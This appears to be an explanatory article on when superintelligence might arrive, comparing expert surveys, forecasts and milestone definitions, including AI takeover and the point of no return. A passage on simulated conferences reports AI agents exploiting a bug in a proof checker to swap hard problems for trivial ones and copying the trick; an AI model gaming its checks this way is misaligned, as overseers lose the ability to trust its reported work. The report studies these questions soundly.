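# When superintelligence might arrive, and whether a takeover would be gradual or sudden

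## What the forecasts are about

People who forecast superintelligence nearly always mean artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have been far better than the best humans for decades, but only at chess. Nobody has built a general system of this kind as of December 2026. As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the history in *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. People also debate whether superintelligence would transform the world, or take control of it, within days or over many years.

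Recent forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than 20 years. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company will likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Six months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its standing panel of AI experts about a milestone that sounds easier. The AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

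Some of that gap is disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and some comes from timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before an eventful autumn. The two groups were also predicting different milestones. The panel's is easier because it demands less skill, but harder because it has a price ceiling and allows no exceptions among occupations. That difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years, but it does mean that subtracting 2027 from 2050 doesn't give the size of the disagreement.

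### Where AI stands in December 2026

Progress has been greatest in mathematics. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. The same day Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

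Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In an earlier forecast, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven by 2040. An early result does not refute that forecast, but it suggests that the experts' dates for mathematics were too late.

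In software, AI agents now work for long stretches, start helper agents and leave notes for one another. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% chance of completing programming tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The median expert on the panel had expected roughly that level by the end of the year. METR more recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This later estimate prompted the November forecasts.

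Physical work still depends on people. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI for years, pointed out in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if people vanished from any major sector of the economy, its output would fall to zero. Combine harvesters, for example, still need people to run them. Robots have not removed the need for people in farming, mining or making the chips that AI runs on.

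### The chain of milestones

Talk of "when AI takes over" usually conflates several events. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the events people might mean, and five of these matter most here.

1. AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's name for the threshold is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world without AI.
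2. AI beats experts at all cognitive work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence lies further on. In the group's definition, its lead over the best humans is twice the lead that the best humans have over the median professional.
3. AI has large effects in the physical world, in the form of new machines, medicines, weapons or power plants.
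4. Humanity passes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
5. AI visibly takes over. A takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse, and a visible one leaves nobody in doubt about it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most familiar term, has no settled place on this list. It loosely means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, so it belongs somewhere near the second event. But definitions differ over whether the AI must match humans or exceed them, and whether it must do all tasks or only the economically valuable ones. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that these differences mattered little while every version of AGI was far away. They matter now because AI abilities are so uneven. A system can be excellent at proofs but poor at something a child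 can do, so it may meet one definition years before another. By April 2025, some serious people had declared AGI achieved, while others still thought it was a decade away.

Even a carefully worded milestone can cover events that are years apart. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. The first event on the list is an example. Suppose an AI company loses all its human researchers. If its AI systems could keep research moving at all, however slowly, Cotra calls them adequate. If losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing the humans, the AI has reached parity. If research would speed up without the humans, much as chess play is now better without human help, the AI has reached supremacy. Cotra guessed that adequacy was a couple of years away, that parity would take another couple, and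 that supremacy would take up to one more. A headline could describe any of the three as "AI automates AI research." SAR is close to parity, except that it compares AI with the best human researchers in the world.

Takeoff is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI either to superintelligence or to its large effects on the world. Much of the confusion over dates comes from treating these two transitions as one.

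The first journey could be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI or superintelligence to follow quickly once a SAR exists. The AI Futures Project was less sure when it published its model in December 2025. Some of its simulations went from SAR to superintelligence in months, while others stalled until more computing power became available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, made his forecast from a slightly earlier point, the full automation of coding, and gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The unevenness that Toner describes could also lengthen the journey, because TED-AI has to be good at nearly everything and a brilliant automated researcher might still read images badly.

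The second step, from thinking to physical effects, faces different obstacles. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a 2025 companion to its scenario work, explains that developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train the next AI, whereas a better chip design takes substantial time to produce at scale. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that the main disagreement is now about this step. Many people who worry little about AI risk accept a very early date for AGI but expect the world to be transformed very late. Some of them doubt that there will be any takeoff. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that reaching an agreed threshold of capability would have no sudden consequences for businesses or for safety. If so, a correct forecast of TED-AI would be of very little help in predicting when daily life will change.

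The point of no return has no fixed place in the order of events. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though it would probably be a drawn-out period rather than a single day. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, argued that it could come years before or years after economic growth speeds up. The abilities needed to neutralise opposition may differ from those needed to rebuild an economy, and they may take effect after different delays. So the fourth event on the list can come before the third, and someone watching factories and growth figures may not get a warning in time.

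Careful forecasters mix these links too. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI year by year. The entry for November 2020 is 2030, based on a remark that gave about a 50% chance of the point of no return happening by then. That is a reasonable stand-in if nothing better survives, but the point of no return is a different event from the arrival of AGI.

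### Reading a distribution over dates

A serious forecast is usually a probability distribution rather than a single year. For every date, the forecaster gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. That chance starts near zero and rises over time, but it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never arrive. The median is the date at which the chance reaches 50%. The mode is the most likely year of arrival, when the chance rises most.

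In AI forecasts, the most likely year and the median year usually differ, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late. As of December 2025, Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The 40% of probability just after the median was spread over more than fifty years, compared with five years for the 40% just before it. In a distribution like this, the most likely year comes well before the median, so a forecaster can sincerely name an early year while thinking that the milestone will probably come later.

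*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of an AI takeover race, set the decisive events in 2027, the group's most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later. When the group published its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, mistakenly compared the old most likely year with a new figure based on medians. They also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that rested on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, a considerably smaller delay than readers of the coverage would have inferred.

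Many forecasts are also conditional. The November 2026 prediction of a SAR in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments might well impose one. To get an overall probability from such a forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely the milestone would be if one happened. Suppose the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, so a milestone that is likely without a slowdown is slightly less likely than not overall.

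The panel's 2050 date is also conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s.

The probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2046, avoids most of these problems. It allows for the milestone never arriving, avoids confusion between median and mode, and puts forecasts with very different shapes on one scale. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the expert panel gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 41% by the end of 2046, and multiplying by the panel's 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives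 roughly a third. (The inputs are medians of separate answers, so the result is approximate.) Kokotajlo, by contrast, gave only a 6% chance in December 2025 that AGI would still not exist in 2050, even though the group's definition of AGI, something like TED-AI, requires more skill than the panel's. The panel thus thinks it more likely than not that the milestone won't arrive by the end of 2046, which Kokotajlo thinks very unlikely. Comparing only their medians, 2050 and 2030, would make this look like a smaller disagreement about timing.

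A single probability for 2046 doesn't show how the chance is spread over the years before it. Two forecasters might both give a 60% chance of arrival by 2046, with one putting nearly all of it before 2030 and the other spreading it evenly over two decades. They would want very different things done in 2027, so the odds for the next few years matter as well.

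## Narrow and general superintelligence

Narrow superintelligence, AI that is far better than any human in one field or family of tasks, has existed for years. No human can beat the chess program Stockfish, and no scientist can match AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. General superintelligence, whose arrival most forecasters are trying to predict, would be that much better than humans in virtually every field. Forecasters who expect it soonest assume that an AI superhuman at AI research would soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything else.

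### Skill and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The examples below come from the paper's grid and show the field as of September 2023.

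| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
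| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but did mathematics at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall. A general system needs no physical skills, but it must be able to learn new tasks.

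Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a model from late 2026, belongs higher up. Mollick tried it before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), called it "almost" AGI, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. That suggests placing it in the general column at about the Competent level, with much higher performance on some tasks, especially in mathematics. Someone else could reasonably place it a row lower or higher. Morris and colleagues supplied no test and declined to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, guessing only that it would be very high but probably not 100%. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

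The grid also has only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as a yes-or-no property. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics, programming and AI research but mediocre at running a hospital doesn't fit neatly in either column, and something like it may well come next.

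### How far above human

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively reserved the word "superintelligence" for intellects that far exceed human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives the full wording. Bostrom's standard is a little stricter than the bottom row of the grid, where any margin over the best human is enough.

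*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a far higher bar by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. In the report's example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and the AI has to beat them reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. An AGI, as the report defines it, only has to match the median human on most cognitive tasks.

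TED-AI, a milestone some forecasters think could arrive in 2027, falls between these two points because it only has to match the best individual experts. The remaining distance may be shorter than it looks, since Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as one system, and a million copies of a top expert in every field would already have a good deal in common with a research field.

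They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once. Scaling is the easiest to measure. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment in it about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade if nothing slows the growth. Even if no single AI rose above human level, the authors find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. The main uncertainty on this route, then, is whether scaling can continue for long enough.

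The other routes are harder to extrapolate. Researchers might replace today's method of training large neural networks, but nobody can predict when such a discovery would happen. Many AGIs might form groups that can do more than any of their members. Or AI might improve itself recursively through better code and chips, better training data, or a division of labour that frees resources for more specialists.

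Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions:

- Developers could run out of good training data.
- They could run short of money, chips or energy.
- Neural networks of the present kind might be inadequate.
- Research tends to get harder as a field matures.
- AI that learns from human concepts might be unable to form new ones, which the report calls the abstraction barrier.
- Nobody knows how to grade general ability once it is beyond the human level.
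- Governments or the public might deliberately slow AI down.

They suggest a possible counterweight to each friction but leave its size open. They worry relatively little about research getting harder. They cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Educating that many more people takes years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. This calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, and they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

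### Superintelligence as a collection of services

General ability might come from many systems together rather than from one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the common picture of superintelligence as a mind that pursues its own goals. He points out that AI development mostly produces services, which are systems that perform particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. One of these tasks is developing new services. Once AI does this well, anyone who needs an ability that no system yet has can get a new service that provides it. The collection of services comes ever closer to covering every task at a superhuman level, although it need not include any general agent. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

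Recursive improvement is also possible with specialised tools, which can take over the many tasks of AI research one after another while people set the direction. Progress could then accelerate sharply without any AI rewriting itself. Drexler thinks such a world would be easier to control, because each service has a bounded job and people can check competing services against one another. He doesn't claim that it would be safe. The same services could help somebody build a dangerous general agent, or give more power to people who mean harm.

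Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler when they describe the group route to superintelligence, but they are more willing than he is to treat the group as an agent. In their account, a fully automated corporation could have aims that differ from those of the AIs within it. These AIs could be copies of one model and exchange information far faster than people do. An AI chief executive might in some sense talk to every employee. Drexler argued that a system of many services is not equivalent to a single agent that maximises a goal, and that collusion among its parts is fragile.

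Who is right probably depends on how people connect the parts. A translation service that answers one request and stops has little opportunity to join a larger plan, while a standing team of AIs with shared notes and an open-ended assignment has much more. AI companies now run teams like this. Drexler's picture also looks dated in one respect, since a single frontier model now does thousands of jobs that he might have expected separate tools to do. The group route is uncertain too. Human groups gain a lot from having different kinds of people, and Genewein and colleagues don't know whether near-copies of one model can gain as much. Today's AI teams mostly benefit from working in parallel.

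### Does skill at AI research spread?

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could in principle be narrow. The most important disagreement behind the current forecasts is probably whether general superintelligence would follow soon after a SAR.

Some people argue that AI that is superhuman at AI research would lead to general superintelligence. AI research produces better ways of learning, which should help with law, biology or management as much as with programming. A system that learns from far fewer examples could make do with existing records. Where there are no records, it could practise in simulations. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, and Google DeepMind trained another system, Adaptive Agent, on a huge number of automatically generated tasks. Hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers could work on any remaining gaps. Reed (2026) rejects this conclusion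 in *The Goodhart Singularity* but notes that it is widely held. According to Reed's summary, *AI 2027* predicted AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year of the full automation of coding.

If an AI could learn on the job as fast as a gifted newcomer, and every copy could share what one copy had learned, it might become expert in a new field soon after entering it. This seems to be the best version of the argument, because it doesn't require the AI to know everything in advance or the data to exist beforehand.

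Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a narrower objection to the inferences drawn from METR's report in the November forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, so anything that speeds up the research brings TED-AI closer. But many people who forecast later dates think this step is limited by factors outside AI research, such as the need to collect data in other fields. METR didn't study those factors. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for one. His objection therefore gives no reason to think the step is slow, but it implies that people who already thought so needn't change their minds because of METR's report.

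Reed argues that people and AIs get good at things by practising them, and that AI companies lack the material to practise most things. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet holds an enormous amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. There is no comparable archive of the steps people take to raise venture capital or negotiate with a militia, and learning from fewer examples doesn't help if there are none. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

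He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, for two reasons. First, an AI that practises in a simulation needs some way to tell whether it is improving, and any substitute for real success can mislead it. The title refers to this problem, known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's example is SWE-Bench, a programming test where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that some information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

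Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how easily the grading can go wrong. AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Grading ought to be easiest in mathematics, and a simulated company or election would offer far more loopholes.

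Reed's argument is strongest against a data centre cut off from the world, but AI companies aren't cut off. Millions of people use their models every day, and Genewein and colleagues think this use could become a significant source of training data. The deployment that Reed considers necessary has therefore partly begun. Copies of a model can also pool their experience, so ten thousand of them could gather years of practice in a day at tasks with quick feedback, such as sales calls, which have a result within the hour. They couldn't do this with drug trials, which take years whoever runs them.

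Reed anticipates the point about learning on the job. He replies that nobody could perfect a general method of learning without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This reply looks like the weakest part of the essay, because developers could leave whole fields out of an AI's training and then see how quickly it picks them up. That test would be imperfect but useful. Reed gives good reasons to expect a delay, longer in fields where feedback is slow, but no way to estimate its length. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, or that the world is likely to look normal in fifty years.

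### What the results of 2026 suggest

The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. In February a senior researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his job to AI, and it failed every task. Epoch then turned this effort into a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the models have to gather context and use tools, and how the staff judge the results by the standard they apply to human work. In October, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

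Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last failing matters most for the dispute, because an AI that can't recognise better work will struggle to train itself by its own judgement.

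These results partly support Reed, since the same models do much better on benchmarks than on ordinary office work. But 82% is far better than February's complete failure, even allowing for the change in tasks. One small employer's work is also a small sample of the economy. If scores keep rising at close to this rate on jobs the models weren't specially trained to do, Reed's case will look much weaker.

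Mathematics went very differently. Besides the results on fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. So in at least one field, AI can do what the best humans had failed to do. But mathematics is also the field where AI can practise endlessly inside a data centre, because Lean makes proofs easy to grade. Both sides would have predicted success there, so it does little to settle the dispute. It also doesn't fully rule out the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could have reached general relativity, and proving a conjecture that humans posed is different from inventing the concepts needed to pose it.

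Theoretical physics is a slightly better test, because it has no equivalent of Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the field. This is some evidence that mathematical skill generalizes, though not very far.

Comparisons between companies, however, suggest that AI ability is not entirely general. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but did poorly at software engineering. If a single general ability explained everything, the same model ought to lead in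 every field. Choices about what to train models on evidently matter too, although gaps of a few points are small enough that a shared ability could still explain much of the performance.

None of this directly tests the optimistic argument, which is about what a SAR would do, because no SAR exists. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) found early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research. For now, AI ability follows the supply of good feedback fairly closely. A much better learner might break that pattern, but nobody has shown one doing so.

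### Consequences for forecasts and policy

Forecasting general superintelligence by way of automated research requires estimating the chance of a SAR by some date and the chance that general ability follows within a given time. Suppose two forecasters read METR's report and both raise their chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 from 30% to 60%. One thinks there is an 80% chance that TED-AI would follow within a year, and the other thinks 10%. The first forecaster's chance of TED-AI by this route rises from 24% to 48% and the second's from 3% to 6%, which leaves them 42 points apart even though they agree completely about the new evidence.

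The disagreement shrinks over a longer period. If AI has to spend five or ten years at work in the economy before it becomes superhuman in most fields, general superintelligence can't arrive in 2028, but there is still plenty of time for it to arrive before the end of 2046. Someone persuaded by Reed should move a lot of probability from the late 2020s into the 2030s, but only slightly lower the total probability that it arrives by the end of 2046.

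Either kind of superintelligence can lead to the other, which complicates policy. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence while letting developers keep building narrow, controllable AI. A ban on general systems could miss a collection of services like Drexler's, in which no single system is general enough to be banned. It could also exempt an automated AI researcher as a narrow tool, and if skill at AI research does spread to other fields, that tool matters more than any other. Some narrow systems would be dangerous even if their skills didn't spread. Morris and colleagues warn about an AI that gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

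A policy aimed only at automated research would miss the most important gains if Reed is right. He thinks the decisive gains would come from hospitals, factories and armies that let AI learn from their work, so the growing attention to what AI companies do internally may be misplaced. The owners of the data from that work would then have more bargaining power than they realise, and he thinks they should use it. A government unsure which account is right could watch both the research inside AI companies and their access to real-world data, but watching data access would involve it in a much larger part of the economy.

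## What surveys of experts say, and how to read them

Researchers have rarely asked experts when superintelligence will arrive. They usually ask when machines will match or beat human workers, and some also ask how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Estimating the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2046 therefore requires combining the two answers, and estimates for the first differ by decades.

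| When | Who answered | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 experts in four groups | Machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| October 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
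| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety | Machines can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on a standing panel | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### Two early surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the oldest survey in the table, though its results can look newer because a copy of their paper went online in 2025. The median respondent gave their milestone a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that, once such machines existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%, so the typical respondent expected superintelligence to follow, but not quickly.

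The four groups were an odd mixture of attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and some of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Someone who travels to a conference on AGI probably takes the idea more seriously than most. The most-cited researchers were more cautious about the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, giving it a 50% chance of happening within thirty years.

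In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed a more eminent group, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

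That poll was at least about the right milestone, but the answers are less informative than they seem because each fellow picked a single box. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have picked "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 2500. The result therefore doesn't imply a 92.5% chance that superintelligence won't come by 2041.

### Every task or every job

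The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition. Other questions were about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both milestones are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both leave out work like jury service, where it matters that a human does it.

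The respondents gave a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For every job, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Straight lines between those points give about a 48% chance for tasks by the end of 2046 and about 15% for jobs. The 50% date for jobs is 69 years after the one for tasks, but it shouldn't be much later, because jobs are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job too.

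Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are so far apart, but they note differences between the questions. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, people asked about jobs had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably makes full automation seem further away. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

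A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the two halves should have held much the same views. Yet the answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 17 years for those who named years and 34 years for those who gave probabilities. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

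There is some reason to favour the earlier of the two headline dates. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had progressed towards human level since they began working in them. Extending those rates of progress gives a median of 19 years to human level, which is much closer to the answer for tasks (24 years) than to the answer for jobs (93 years). This is weak support, though, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

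The respondents didn't expect superintelligence to follow quickly after high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years, the same figure as in Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier, and a 60% chance within thirty. Yet respondents saw roughly an even chance that the standard argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In that argument, AI takes over nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Forecasters such as Lifland, who gave superintelligence a 60% chance within three years of fully automated coding, disagree with the typical researcher about how soon superintelligence would follow at least as much as about when human-level AI will arrive.

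### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to the same people every month or so, which makes changes of mind easier to see. It draws on more professions than the 2023 survey did. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

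Wave 8, the survey round that produced the AGI dates, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The panel had already raised its expectations over the previous nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute asked twice how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

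The safety leaders in the table were attending a February 2026 summit on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their definition of AGI included physical jobs, and several said this had pushed their dates later. Half of the dates they gave for a 50% chance of AGI still fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. All 59 leaders therefore put the chance of AGI before the end of 2046 above 50%, while the typical LEAP expert put it below that.

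LEAP has run at least two more waves since then. The institute's summaries of them contain no new date for AGI, but they do show what the experts think very capable AI would lead to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a "rapid" scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies in that scenario to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%.

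An economy growing 5% a year doubles in about 14 years. That would be a historic boom for a rich country, but it is modest for a world that has had AI as good as the best humans for twenty years. Either these experts expect factories, laws and habits to limit AI's economic effect for a very long time, or some of them didn't fully imagine the scenario. The forecast supports a gradual transformation only if the first explanation is right.

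Opinions about whether to slow down may be changing as well. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 35% of researchers preferred slower AI progress over the next five years and 39% preferred faster. In November 2026, Sandle reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions are too different for a direct comparison. If governments acted on such views, a forecast that assumes uninterrupted progress would be too early. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

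### Working out a figure for 2046

If AGI arrives before 2100, the LEAP dates imply about a 41% chance that it arrives by the end of 2046. Multiplying that by the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives an overall chance of about 33%.

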